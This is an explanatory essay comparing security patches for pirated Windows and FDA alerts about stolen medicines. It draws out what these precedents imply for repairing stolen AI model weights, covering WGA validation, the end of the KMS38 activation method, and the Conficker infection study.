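# Security updates for pirated software and alerts about stolen medicines, and what they imply for stolen AI models

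## The problem of protecting holders who cannot be identified

Companies and public agencies sometimes try to protect holders of stolen or pirated goods whom they cannot identify. Pirated copies of Windows, for example, have the same security flaws as paid ones, so Microsoft has had to set a policy on whether they receive the same fixes. Withholding fixes makes piracy less attractive, but it also leaves computers open to attack, including some whose owners believe they bought Windows honestly.

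Medicine regulators face this problem after a theft. When thieves steal medicine from a warehouse or truck, dishonest distributors may sell some of it back into ordinary trade, and by then nobody can vouch for how the thieves stored it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot contact the patients who will end up with the medicine, because no record connects them to the stolen packages. Instead, it publishes a warning to everyone that lists the numbers printed on the packages.

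An AI developer could face a similar question. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model on their own hardware. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, explained that a company running its own model can put safeguards around it, but those safeguards mean nothing once somebody else has the weights. Cappos was speaking of models whose makers publish the weights on purpose, but the same would apply to stolen weights. If a developer discovered a dangerous fault in a model after someone had stolen it, the developer could correct the copy on its own servers. It is much less clear whether the developer could also get the correction to the people running the stolen copy, and whether it should try.

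For now the question is mostly hypothetical. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report, says that few cases of stolen weights are known. The complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic have made about Chinese firms mostly concern the training of new models on the answers of existing ones, which produces different weights and leaves no stolen copy to repair. Theft is still plausible. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times story, reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of five levels on a security scale by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level can repel ordinary attacks but remains exposed to espionage by the most capable states.

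### Patches, lots and recalls

A security update, or patch, changes software to close a flaw that attackers can use. Patches matter most against worms, malicious programs that spread from machine to machine without any action by the user. Vendors stop issuing free patches when a product reaches its end of support, as Microsoft did for Windows 7 on 14 January 2020. Microsoft has made exceptions, including one during the WannaCry attack of May 2017.

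Microsoft uses an online check called validation to decide whether a copy of Windows is licensed. It calls a copy that fails "non-genuine", a term that covers more than piracy. According to Microsoft's *About Genuine Windows*, a copy can fail because a repair technician reinstalled Windows with a different product key, because the owner installed one licensed copy on two computers, or because the owner unknowingly bought a counterfeit. Microsoft adds that failures are common among copies from online auctions and copies on second-hand computers.

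The basic identifier for medicines is the lot number, a code on the package that shows which batch it came from. Recalls and public alerts both use it. In a recall, a manufacturer withdraws a product through the distribution chain that sold it, and each wholesaler and pharmacy can pass the request on to its own customers. A recall alone cannot retrieve stolen packages because they have left that chain. When an issuer cannot identify the people affected, it issues a public alert to everyone, as the FDA did after the theft of the insulin Levemir in 2009.

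The two measures can still work together. The FDA's Michael Chappell wrote to trade associations on 28 April 2010 that the right response may, in some cases, be to withdraw the legitimate packages that share a lot number with the stolen ones (the letter is printed in full in Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Urges Industry Steps to Prevent Cargo Theft*, 2010). FreightWaves' *FDA warns of cargo theft risk* explained that the purpose is to end confusion between the two, even at significant cost to the manufacturer. Once the legitimate packages are off the shelves, any that remain with that lot number are suspect.

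### Unwitting holders, knowing holders and thieves

Illicit goods can have three kinds of holder. An unwitting holder does not know that anything is wrong, like a firm with convincing counterfeits or a patient whose pharmacy bought from a crooked wholesaler. A knowing holder is aware of the goods' origin but did not commit the theft, like someone who downloads a copy of Windows with the licence check disabled. The thief took the goods or made the illegal copy. Industry research has long recognised that intent varies. *Partner Piracy Impact Study* (Bibby, Gantz and White, 2008), which Microsoft co-sponsored, defined piracy as any use of unlicensed software, whether "deliberate or inadvertent".

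In practice, some holders are neither fully unwitting nor fully knowing. In his letter, Chappell urged the trade to be sceptical of unusually low prices and of sellers from outside the normal distribution chain, and a pharmacist who ignores both signs is not quite innocent. The thief's position also depends on what was stolen. Someone who steals a truckload of insulin wants to sell it, not inject it, so a warning about its condition hurts the thief's business without making the thief any safer. A thief who copies an AI model, however, may well want to use it.

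A company might use a stolen model unwittingly if it bought a service without knowing which model runs beneath it. Something like this already happens with models that anyone may lawfully download. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that American businesses widely use Chinese models with published weights, and that much of this use is hard to track. But a customer of such a service would have no weights to repair. Only the operator could install a fix, and the operator might know where the model came from.

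### How many holders do not know

The case for helping illicit holders is easiest to make for the unwitting ones, so it matters whether there are many of them. The most specific evidence on software comes from a white paper that Microsoft published in March 2009 about 30 medium-sized firms in the United Kingdom. According to eWeek, a third-party agency reviewed the firms' software for Microsoft. Thousands of firms go through such reviews each year, but in these 30 the reviewers examined any counterfeits more closely. Eleven of the firms, or 37%, had unknowingly bought counterfeit Microsoft products, including Windows and Office.

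Microsoft (2009) described the counterfeits' professional packaging, which imitated even the embedded holograms, and said that counterfeiters charged just under the genuine price. The 11 firms with counterfeits had spent an average of $10,222 each, and Softpedia's *Spending $10,222 for non-genuine products* (2009) gave the total as $112,439.

Microsoft commissioned the study and announced the figures as part of a campaign to make businesses check their software and buy from reliable sellers. The only information on how the firms were selected is a brief statement by Kochis (2009), the company's director of Genuine Windows, who called them "randomly selected" in *The Surprising Risks of Counterfeit Software in Businesses* without describing the procedure. He also mistakenly gave the 37% as a share of the software examined. Microsoft's *Software Asset Management information for partners* correctly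 gives it as a share of the businesses. The sample was also small. Even with perfectly random selection, 11 out of 30 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true share from about 22% to 54%.

It is also hard to be sure that the firms used counterfeits "unknowingly". Kochis inferred from the quality of the fakes that the firms had probably bought them in good faith. That is reasonable, but a firm that knew would also have reason to act surprised when reviewed. Larry Seltzer, who wrote the eWeek article, was puzzled about how buyers could have been fooled, because Windows requires activation, which ties a product key to one particular machine. The workarounds he had seen involved such overt hacking that only a very credulous buyer could have taken the result for a legitimate product. The only explanation he could think of was that the counterfeiters used stolen site licences, but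 he had believed that those did not last long in circulation.

Complaints from buyers also support the finding. Microsoft announced in December 2009 that it had received more than 150,000 voluntary reports in two years from people who had unknowingly bought counterfeits (Microsoft, 2009). It later put the number at more than 450,000 over eight years and said that these buyers had paid nearly full price. Both counts rely on buyers' own accounts. They also omit buyers who never noticed, so the true number could be much higher.

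Unwitting holders exist and are probably numerous, but their share of all holders is unknown. Matt Lundy, an assistant general counsel at Microsoft, cited an industry survey in which 39% of all software installed on computers in 2016 lacked a proper licence, but that figure does not separate people who were deceived from those who were careless or acted deliberately.

### Reasons to help

The most direct reason to protect holders is their own safety. Chappell wrote that several patients had suffered adverse reactions to stolen drugs, most likely because the drugs were improperly stored and handled. Such a patient has done nothing wrong and usually cannot see the danger. The same reasoning applies to the British firms with counterfeit Windows. It is weaker for holders who knew what they had and accepted some risk to avoid paying, and weakest for the thief.

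An unpatched computer is equally dangerous to others whether its owner pirated the software deliberately or was duped into buying it. Dustin Childs, a security program manager at Microsoft, wrote in *IRL* (Childs, 2010) that the Conficker and Blaster worms infect computers whether or not their copies of Windows are licensed, then spread to other systems. The security writer Bruce Schneier similarly argued in *Microsoft Permits Pirated Software to Receive Security Patches* (Schneier, 2005) that everyone benefits when all software, including pirated software, is more secure. Spoiled insulin, by contrast, harms the person who injects it and does not spread. With medicines, third parties are at risk mainly when the holder is a pharmacy or wholesaler whose stock eventually reaches patients.

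The issuer may also benefit. Chappell told the associations that a prompt notice after a theft makes the goods harder to sell back into legitimate trade and can spare the manufacturer from withdrawing the whole lot. Microsoft's gain is less certain. Readers who commented on Schneier's article suspected, without offering evidence, that the company wanted to save the reputation of Windows, which people blamed for spam and viruses, or that it would rather people pirate Windows than use Linux, a free rival. Schneier cared less about Microsoft's motive than about whether the policy was effective.

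The two precedents differ in whether protecting the holder also serves the company's commercial interest. An alert about stolen medicine protects the holder by making the goods worthless, which serves both the patient's safety and the manufacturer's commercial interest. A patch protects the holder by improving the pirated copy, so Microsoft gives something up when it patches a copy that nobody paid for. A developer that repaired a stolen AI model would be in Microsoft's position, and the thief might be among those who benefit.

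### What has to go right

Good reasons do not make an attempt succeed. Four conditions must hold: someone can recognise the affected copy, the fix or the news of it reaches the holder, the holder acts, and the remedy works on that particular copy. They work as a chain, so the share of copies that an attempt protects is a product:

protected share = recognised × reached × acted on × remedied

Each factor is a share of the copies that passed the step before it. With illustrative values of 90%, 50%, 50% and 90%, the attempt protects only about 20% of copies, even though at least half of the copies that reach each step pass it. If any factor is zero, the attempt protects no copies.

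Stolen medicine is easy to recognize when every package with a given lot number was stolen. This was true of the stolen Gonal-f, an injectable fertility drug, that FDA (2018) warned about, so patients only had to check their lot number against the list. Recognition is much harder when thieves take only part of a lot and pharmacies legitimately hold the rest. The problem hardly arises for Windows, because licensed and pirated copies of the same version share the same flaws, so nobody needs to know which copies are pirated to repair them.

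Some fixes reach holders by push delivery, which means they arrive automatically, as Windows updates can. The alternative is pull delivery, where the holder has to learn of the problem and then fetch the remedy or act on the advice. Alerts about stolen medicine depend on pull delivery. The notices on FDA's *Cargo Thefts* page listed the stolen products and their lot numbers and explained how to check a package and what to do with a stolen one, but they help only people who see them or hear about them.

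The demands on the holder vary just as much. A patient has to stop using a medicine that may have been expensive and find a replacement, and a pharmacy has to take a loss on its stock. A Windows user may only need to leave automatic updates on, though someone who knows their copy is pirated could worry that any contact with Microsoft will expose the piracy.

Medicines meet the last condition because the remedy is to stop taking them, which works for every package. A software fix may not work on every copy. When Microsoft issued a fix for BlueKeep, a flaw that a worm could have exploited, it was unclear whether pirated copies would accept it. AskWoody's *Yes, pirate copies of Win XP and Win7 can install the “wormable”* concluded that they apparently would, through the normal update service on Windows 7 and by manual download on Windows XP. The holder of a stolen AI model can alter its weights,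 so the developer could not assume that the stolen copy still matched the original.

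## Which copies of Windows receive security updates

Since 2005, Microsoft has refused many downloads to copies of Windows that fail its licence check but has kept offering them security updates. That rule has barely changed, but Microsoft has changed how it delivers the updates and what it asks of users. Since October 2025, these changes have made a large difference to anyone still using Windows 10.

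### Activation and validation

Microsoft checks a copy of Windows in two stages. The first is activation, in which the owner enters a 25-character product key or Windows uses a digital entitlement, an electronic licence that replaces the typed key. Microsoft then pairs the key or entitlement with the PC's hardware configuration. Most PCs activate over the internet, but Microsoft's *Product activation for Windows* also describes an automated telephone line. One activation is usually enough unless the owner significantly changes the hardware.

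The second stage, validation, happens online and can be repeated. Microsoft matches the PC's hardware profile against its key or entitlement and checks that the important licensing files are intact. Windows checks the key when it downloads updates, and the owner may have to validate the copy before downloading anything Microsoft reserves for genuine copies. If the copy fails validation, the owner sees the reason and advice on fixing the problem.

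Microsoft introduced validation in September 2004 as Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA). It was voluntary at first, and users had to supply details such as their product key and the name of the PC's manufacturer. *Microsoft Lowers the Boom on Illegal Windows Copies* (Galli, 2005) reports that Microsoft had automated most of this by July 2005. Microsoft asked the user for permission, then installed a small program that scanned the system in the background. If the copy passed, the program stored a record of the licence on the PC, and the user could receive every update from then on. David Lazar, Microsoft's director for Genuine Windows, said that Microsoft collected nothing it could use to identify or contact the user.

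### The routes that Microsoft closed in 2005

In late January 2005 Microsoft announced that WGA, its licence check, would become compulsory by the middle of the year. The Register's *MS updates* explained that a copy of Windows would have to pass the check before its user could download anything from the Windows Update website or the Download Center. Pirated copies would still get security patches through Automatic Updates, a Windows feature that fetches patches without the user visiting a website.

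The plan still alarmed people who worked in security. Rick Fleming, chief technical officer of the security firm Digital Defense, said in *Is Mandatory Windows Validation a Security Risk?* (Naraine, 2005) that some users would refuse to validate and that their unpatched machines would be a bigger threat. *Pirated Windows to Remain Unpatched* (Schneier, 2005) responded to an Associated Press report on the plan. Its title went further than the report, which stated that pirated copies could still get security fixes, though in fewer ways. Even so, fewer machines might be patched, because someone who had switched off Automatic Updates and relied on the website would now face a licence check there and might give up.

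The compulsory check began on 26 July 2005 and applied to Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Some 80 million people used the affected services every month, and only a small fraction of them had tried the voluntary version. Lazar told Galli that Microsoft would withhold everything except critical security fixes from users who did not validate. They would not get new versions of Windows Media Player, for instance, or Microsoft's new anti-spyware program, so the exemption covered patches but not all security software.

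Two accounts agree that non-genuine copies of Windows could receive security updates through Automatic Updates, but differ on whether users could also download them manually. A news report that Schneier quoted at the launch said security updates were available to everyone, either automatically or by manual download. In *Microsoft*, a 2009 article for Tom's Hardware, Yam wrote that non-genuine copies of Windows XP could use Automatic Updates but not the update websites.

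Microsoft also offered legitimate copies to people who had bought counterfeits. Under its Genuine Windows Offer, anyone who sent in the counterfeit disc, proof of purchase and a report on the seller received a free copy. Users who could not provide all three could file a report and buy a key at a reduced price, $99 for Windows XP Home or $149 for Professional.

Schneier noted that somebody had cracked the check within 24 hours. Determined pirates could get around it, so it probably had most effect on people who did not know their copy was pirated or did not want to tamper with it.

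### The argument over patching pirates

Galli asked Lazar why Microsoft was still giving security updates to illegal users. Lazar answered that the company was making a trade-off between converting a high proportion of them into paying customers and "the public health on the Internet". If Microsoft withheld security fixes, some users of pirated copies would pay to get them. The others would keep running unpatched copies and endanger everyone else. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends partly on the size of the two groups, and Lazar didn't estimate either. Economists have since formally modelled the choice of whether to withhold fixes.

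His colleague Bonnie MacNaughton, who led Microsoft's anti-piracy enforcement in the United States, expected between 12 and 13 million unlicensed new PCs in the country over the following year. She thought that a substantial percentage of their owners would not know. This weakens the case for withholding patches, because people who do not know that their copy is pirated feel no pressure to pay for it until they find out. Microsoft could alert them without putting anyone at risk by refusing them a new media player.

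Schneier argued that leaving pirated copies of Windows unpatched also makes paying customers less secure. He understood why Microsoft wanted to fight piracy but thought this was a bad way to do it. When the company exempted security patches in July, he wrote that it deserved praise. But in replies to readers, he called Microsoft's approach to security entirely an economic decision and agreed that the problem would be easier to fix if users could sue the company or regulators could put pressure on it.

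Mike Cherry, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, took the opposite side in Naraine's article. He accepted that criminals could use unpatched machines to send spam or flood websites with traffic. But he saw no reason why Microsoft should have to fix something that people had stolen, and thought that internet service providers should deal with the infected machines instead. He also doubted that patching would help much, because patches might not work properly on pirated copies, and people who did not know whether their copy was pirated were unlikely to install patches promptly anyway.

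Cherry is right that someone who steals software has no claim on the company that made it, but Schneier's argument rests on what Microsoft owes its paying customers. If it owes them protection, and unpatched pirated copies endanger them, then patching those copies is part of serving those customers. The burden is also lighter than Cherry implied, because Microsoft has to write each patch for its customers anyway. As one reader of Yam's article pointed out, the only added costs are bandwidth and lost sales to the few people who would have bought Windows to get the patches. That reader assumed such people are rare, but Lazar's trade-off leaves open how many there are.

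Other readers of the same article pointed out that validation sometimes wrongly rejects a licensed copy. If Microsoft then withheld a patch and a worm destroyed the owner's files, a paying customer would have good reason to blame the company. Even someone who agrees with Cherry that pirates deserve nothing therefore has a reason to support patching every copy.

Cherry's practical doubts are harder to answer, because no policy on who may have a patch can settle them.

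Fleming pointed out that many small firms bought one copy of a program and installed it on several machines, and he suggested an amnesty to soften the new check's effect on them. Cherry objected that an amnesty penalises firms that paid from the start, because their competitors get the same software on easier terms. This objection applied less to the Genuine Windows Offer, because Microsoft designed it for people who had bought counterfeits and gave free copies only to those who could document the purchase.

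### Repeating the promise, 2009 to 2015

In 2009, four years after the launch, Paul Cooke, who worked on Windows security at Microsoft, wrote that there seemed to be "a myth" that the company limited security updates to genuine users. Yam quoted his correction that "all security updates go to all users". People with non-genuine copies could also install service packs, which are large collections of fixes, important updates for reliability and compatibility, and Internet Explorer 8, which had security features that older versions lacked. Microsoft could still block them from installing software that merely added value.

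Cooke's statement also covered the forthcoming Windows 7. On Windows Vista and Windows 7, users whose copy failed validation could find and install security updates through the Windows Update control panel, without relying on automatic updates.

Childs repeated the policy in 2010 on behalf of the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that handles reports of security flaws. His main reason was the threat from worms. He said people often asked him who received security updates, and he encouraged them to install the updates "without fear", which suggests he knew some users were afraid to.

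People were still relying on Cooke's 2009 statement in 2019, when Microsoft issued its fix for the BlueKeep flaw. Every article AskWoody had seen on whether pirated copies would receive the fix cited his statement. By then, the Microsoft blog that had published it was defunct and Cooke worked for a healthcare company.

In 2015, Microsoft offered Windows 10 as a free upgrade to owners of genuine copies of Windows 7 and 8.1, who would receive security updates for as long as Microsoft supported the device. The offer excluded non-genuine copies. Microsoft said that PCs with such copies might still be able to install Windows 10, but the copy would remain non-genuine and unsupported, and the desktop would show a watermark to alert the user. Microsoft acknowledged that many of these users were unwitting victims of piracy, and it planned discounted upgrades with some PC manufacturers for people whose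 older devices had non-genuine copies.

### Windows 11, and Windows 10 after October 2025

Microsoft does not support non-genuine copies of Windows, but in its current guidance for Windows 10 and 11 it promises that they will "always" be able to get critical security updates. It reserves many other updates for genuine copies.

The current promise may be slightly narrower than Cooke's. He referred to all security updates, while Microsoft now refers to critical ones, and its severity ratings distinguish critical flaws from important ones. On Windows 11 this probably makes little difference, because Microsoft delivers its fixes in cumulative packages. Microsoft's *November 11, 2025—KB5068861 (OS Builds 26200.7171 and 26100.7171)* (2025), the release notes for one monthly update, describes a single package containing the latest security fixes and other improvements. Windows downloads and installs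 it automatically, and the notes list no licence requirement. Microsoft would have to make a separate package to give non-genuine copies only the critical fixes.

The promise helps Windows 10 users much less. On 14 October 2025, Microsoft ended support and routine free security updates for the ordinary editions, whether or not the copy was licensed. A Windows 10 PC now receives new security fixes only if somebody enrols it in Extended Security Updates (ESU). TechRepublic's *Free Windows 10 Security Updates Run Until 2027* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ESU has been extended to 12 October 2027.

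To enrol, a PC must have Windows 10 version 22H2, the last version, and a recent security update. It also needs a licensing package, which Microsoft delivers automatically, but this package doesn't enrol the PC or contain any security fixes. According to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, the owner must then open the Windows Update settings, choose to enrol and sign in to a Microsoft account. Enrolment is free for people who sync their PC settings. Others can pay $30 or redeem 1,000 Microsoft Rewards points. Once enrolled, the PC receives the fixes through Windows Update, including any it has missed since October 2025.

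Businesses have to use a separate programme, for which Microsoft charges $61 per device in the first year. The price doubles each year and coverage lasts at most three years, so full coverage costs $427 per device. A firm that joins in the second year must also pay for the first.

It is unclear whether a non-genuine copy can enrol in the programme. Windows Latest (2025), a news site, reported in June that enrolment requires a genuine, activated copy. Microsoft lists conditions about the edition, installed updates and account, but none about activation or whether the copy is genuine. Microsoft may enforce a condition that it does not list for consumers, or the news site may have assumed one.

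Even if non-genuine copies are eligible, their holders must do more to get updates than in 2005. Automatic Updates worked without an account, and Lazar could assure users that validation was anonymous. Now Microsoft attaches the ESU licence to the account used to enrol. In September, Windows Latest (2025) reported Microsoft's confirmation that coverage lapses if the user does not sign in to that account at least once every 60 days. This is little work for holders who do not know their copy is pirated, provided they hear about the programme. Those who do know may prefer to go without the fixes rather than connect a pirated copy to an account.

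Microsoft recommends moving to Windows 11, where security updates still arrive automatically, but many older PCs do not meet its hardware requirements.

### The update that disabled KMS38

Security updates can also carry changes that work against piracy. Massgrave publishes tools that activate Windows without a licence. One of its methods, KMS38, had been in circulation for years but stopped working after the monthly security update of November 2025, as the tools' author confirmed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft takes out the trash*. DragonSlayer101, in *Your pirated copy of Windows might have just stopped working*, reported that PCs were losing their activation and showing messages that urged users to buy a licence. Until then, these PCs could install all the official updates that licensed PCs could.

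Neowin's *Microsoft axes popular free Windows 11/10 KMS activation hack* traced the change that ended KMS38 activation to an optional update from October. Users could decline that update, but Microsoft includes the non-security changes from each month's optional update in the next month's security update, so everyone who installed the November security fixes also received the change. Microsoft supplies the update as a single package, so KMS38 users could not install the fixes without the change.

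KMS38 users lost their activation, though Microsoft may not have intended this. Both news articles presented the change as a deliberate block, but their direct confirmation came from Massgrave. Microsoft's release notes list fixes for things like gaming handhelds and Task Manager but nothing about activation, so the change might have been a side effect of other work on Windows.

The direct penalty was mild. Windows Central expected the affected PCs to return to an unactivated state, with a watermark on the screen and limits on personalisation. They should still receive security updates, since Microsoft promises those to non-genuine copies. The indirect effect could be more serious, because anyone who has seen a security update remove their activation has a reason to block the next one. It is unknown how many people did.

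In 2026 Microsoft announced a hardware check for the servers that organisations use to activate their own PCs. TechSpot thought the check might end one kind of piracy, and some reports claimed that pirated copies on ordinary PCs would stop working. Notebookcheck corrected those reports, explaining that the check applies to the server and changes nothing on an individual's PC. It attributed the misunderstanding partly to the loss of KMS38, which had led people to assume that Microsoft's next change would have the same effect.

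## Why pirated copies often stay unpatched

Microsoft's promise only protects people who install the updates, and many users of pirated Windows do not. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten noted in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that these users often switch off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their copy. ITBusiness.ca's *Pirated Windows software boosting malware infection, says Microsoft* described a milder fear, that Windows Update would detect a pirated copy and add nagging messages to it. Neither source measured how common these fears are, but the milder one was well founded, because Microsoft used its update service to deliver such messages from 2006 onwards.

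### A licence reminder that arrived as an update

In 2005 Microsoft let copies of Windows that failed validation keep using Automatic Updates. Less than a year later, it began using Automatic Updates to send out WGA Notifications, an anti-piracy program that reminded users when their copy was not genuine. Microsoft tested the program in Norway and Sweden from November 2005 and expanded the test to more countries the following spring. Computerworld's *Chinese blast Microsoft over 'black screen' piracy notice* (2008) reported that most Windows XP machines downloaded and installed the program automatically because Microsoft had labelled it "high priority". InternetNews' *Microsoft Revises Controversial WGA* (2006) reported that customers were angry to find it on their PCs as though it were a bug fix or security update, and angrier still to learn that it contacted Microsoft every day.

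Microsoft (2006) answered that the program was optional and that people who declined it would still receive high-priority updates. The company said that the regular contact only fetched a settings file, but admitted that it should have told customers this was happening. Anyone who followed the dispute closely could therefore refuse the reminders and keep getting patches, but it was easier for people nervous about a pirated copy to turn off all updates.

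Microsoft later made the reminders opt-in and gave them normal priority. The Windows XP version also had no "kill switch" to cripple a PC that failed the check, as Computerworld's *Microsoft to roll out new version of WGA* explained. Windows Vista was harsher at first. If a copy was suspected of being pirated, little worked except the web browser, according to InformationWeek's *Microsoft May Have Mistakenly Pegged Half A Million As Pirates*. Microsoft backed away from disabling features about a year after Vista's release. Until then, Vista users had reason to fear losing the use of a pirated copy.

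### Licensed copies that failed the check

Validation errors also gave paying customers a reason to be wary. On 2 October 2006, a fault on a Microsoft server caused licensed copies of Windows XP to start failing validation. Microsoft said that the problem lasted about 24 hours and could affect PCs with volume licence keys, which let a large organisation use one key to install Windows on many machines. But the company acknowledged in *WGA service outage* (2006) that a PC might store the wrong result and use it for up to 90 days.

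A second fault, in August 2007, lasted about a day. The Register (2007) reported that the affected machines temporarily lost some features and all optional updates, but could still get security updates. Microsoft thus kept its promise even for copies it had wrongly classed as pirated. But the owner of a licensed PC who saw a message that Windows was not genuine had little reason to know that security updates were still available.

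By January 2007, people had run the check on 512 million copies, and 114 million had failed. Lazar, the director for Genuine Windows, said that such errors made up less than half a percent of the failures, which InformationWeek calculated could still mean 571,000 people. Kochis had attributed about 80% of an earlier 60 million failures to stolen volume keys, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft defends WGA*. That supports Seltzer's guess that counterfeiters used stolen site licences to get past activation.

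Of the 114 million, only 56,000 filed the seller report that Microsoft required under its Genuine Windows Offer. Many had presumably downloaded Windows themselves and had no seller to report. Still, such a low number suggests that few people with pirated copies will approach the company even when it offers them something.

InformationWeek also wrongly told its readers that Windows XP had to pass the check before they could get automatic security updates. A reader with a pirated copy might well have concluded that there was no point in leaving updates on.

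### The black desktops in China

In October 2008 Microsoft released a new version of the reminder program for Windows XP Professional in China. If a copy failed validation, the desktop background turned black and a permanent notice appeared in the corner of the screen. Users could restore their wallpaper, but the background turned black again an hour later. Microsoft had already introduced the same change in other countries, including the United States.

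Microsoft again delivered its anti-piracy program through the update service. Chen (2008) wrote in *Screens go black as XP patches strike fakes* that users had unknowingly downloaded it through automatic updates. A Microsoft spokeswoman told Computerworld that the program installed only after the user accepted the download, though she admitted that people might have clicked without noticing the licence terms.

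Chinese users learned of the plan about a week in advance. According to a press report reposted in the forum thread *微软20日将验证Windows盗版将黑屏(讨论与解决方法)* (2008), countless users of pirated copies rushed to switch off automatic updates. The report gives no figures, but it is the most direct account of the behaviour that Asghari and colleagues described.

Some companies feared lawsuits as well as black screens. The reporter had heard from three firms with 200 to 400 PCs each, fewer than a tenth of which had come with licensed software. Their lawyers worried that Microsoft could collect evidence through the update service and sue. Zhang Yaqin, the acting head of Microsoft's business in Greater China, promised that Microsoft would not use its data that way. A colleague said that users could remove the program, but warned that they would lose the services for genuine copies and that hackers might attack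 their PCs. That warning seems to conflict with Microsoft's assurance in 2006 that declining the program carried no penalty.

Reports differ on how many screens went black. Chen reported thousands, while Tan (2008), in *Sparks fly as computer screens go black*, found few cases on the first day and Scientific American's *The China syndrome* mentioned several dozen. The anger spread well beyond the people whose screens went black. Dong Zhengwei, a Beijing lawyer, filed a complaint with the Ministry of Public Security and called Microsoft "the biggest hacker in China". The Washington Times (2008) reported that people with licensed copies turned their own screens black in protest. It added that Dong thought the plan implied that Microsoft could hack all its users, not just the pirates.

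Microsoft may not have gained many sales in return. In an online poll by the Chinese portal Sina, 86% of 90,000 respondents said the new program would not make them buy a legal copy. Angry users were probably the most likely to vote, so the true share may be lower.

### Six years of the Conficker worm

Users who had switched off updates soon needed one to protect them from Conficker, a worm first detected in November 2008. It spread through a flaw that Microsoft had only just patched. By January 2009 a third of all machines still lacked the patch, including many with legitimate copies of Windows. Conficker also disabled Windows updates on the machines it infected, which made it harder to remove.

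Asghari and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, used the worm to study which countries had the most infections and how quickly each country cleared them. Every day, infected machines tried to contact a list of internet addresses for new instructions. Security researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, took control of the addresses and recorded each machine that connected, an arrangement known as a sinkhole. The logs ran from February 2009 to September 2014, and the Delft team analysed 62 countries.

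A sinkhole records internet (IP) addresses, not computers, and one computer may use several addresses in a week. To reduce double counting, the team took the average number of different addresses per hour and divided it by each country's number of broadband subscribers. They fitted a curve to each country's figures that grows to a peak and then declines by a steady percentage. Since Conficker could infect Windows XP and Vista but not Windows 7, they divided the height of each peak by the two older versions' combined market share to estimate peak infections per vulnerable user.

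They compared this estimate with two national characteristics. One was an index of ICT development, which measures a country's access to information and communication technology and its people's skill in using it. The other was the piracy rate, the share of software without a licence as estimated by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group. The regression was:

log(peak infections per vulnerable user) = α + β₁ × ICT development + β₂ × piracy rate + ε

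Here α is a constant and ε is the part that the two characteristics don't explain. The team scaled both characteristics so that a one-unit increase is a move from one standard deviation below the average country to one standard deviation above it.

High-piracy countries had peaks about 5.5 times as high as low-piracy countries with the same ICT development, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 9 times. The regression uses logarithms, so this ratio is e^1.7, where 1.7 is the coefficient for piracy (standard error 0.27). Countries with low ICT development had peaks about 2.2 times as high as those with high development (coefficient −0.78). Together, the two characteristics accounted for 78% of the variation between countries.

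Cleanup was slow everywhere. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, halving about every year and a half. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, which suggests that people with infected machines were less likely than others to upgrade.

The team found no significant difference in cleanup rates between countries with and without national cleanup programmes (p = 0.54). Germany's programme, for example, identified people with infected PCs, notified them through their internet providers and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Few countries had a programme, so the test could have missed a modest effect, and staff in Germany said that much of the country's response to Conficker had come before their centre opened. Internet providers may also have ignored the worm because its creators had lost control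 of it.

Two North American providers that did notify customers also told the team that some ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. A notice is a form of pull delivery, and it left the fix to people who had already failed to patch. Asghari and colleagues concluded that automatic updates were among the strongest tools available, and supported delivering them to every machine, including those with unlicensed copies.

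### What national figures leave open

The Conficker study compared countries, so it cannot show that people with pirated copies were the ones who caught the worm. Suppose 20% of copies are pirated in one country and 80% in another, and a worm infects 1% of machines in the first and 5% in the second, regardless of whether their copies are licensed. The second country has more piracy and more infections, but having a pirated copy doesn't raise anyone's risk. Its infection rate might be higher because its machines get less maintenance. Adjusting for ICT development removes some such differences, but a single broad index is unlikely to capture them all.

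Even if piracy caused the infections, fear of updates might not be the reason. Asghari and colleagues pointed out that pirated software sometimes contains malware. Computers running pirated software could also have infected licensed ones. Comparing individual users would then understate the harm from piracy, because some of it would fall on people who had paid.

Microsoft had made a similar argument from its own figures in 2009. Jeff Williams, a manager at its Malware Protection Center, claimed "a direct correlation between piracy and the malware infection rate" and attributed it to users' reluctance to run Windows Update. He named China, Brazil and France as countries with more piracy and less use of Windows Update than the United States. But ITBusiness.ca showed that, of the three, only Brazil had a high infection rate. Several countries Williams had not named fitted his claim better.

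| Country | Unlicensed software (BSA, 2008) | Infected PCs per 1,000 checked (first half of 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia and Montenegro | 74% (Serbia) | 97.2 |
| Turkey | 64% | 32.3 |
| Brazil | 58% | 25.4 |
| South Korea | 43% | 21.3 |
| Spain | 42% | 21.6 |
| World | 41% | 8.7 |
| United States | 20% | 8.2 |
| France | above the US rate (Microsoft) | 7.9 |
| China | over four times the US rate (Microsoft) | 6.7 |

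Spain and South Korea had almost the same piracy rate as the world as a whole but more than twice the infection rate, so something other than piracy must strongly affect infection rates. China is the most striking exception, but its figure may be misleading. Microsoft counted infections with its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which it distributes through automatic updates. A PC with these switched off would usually not have run the latest version, so the count probably missed many of the people Williams was talking about. China's low figure is therefore weak evidence against him, and the other countries' figures support him only weakly.

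### Pirated Windows in China during WannaCry

In May 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted files on Windows machines that lacked a patch released in March. China's national emergency response centre counted nearly 35,000 infected IP addresses worldwide by the morning of 14 May, about 18,000 of them in China, according to Global Voices' *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry*. The victims included police stations, universities and petrol stations.

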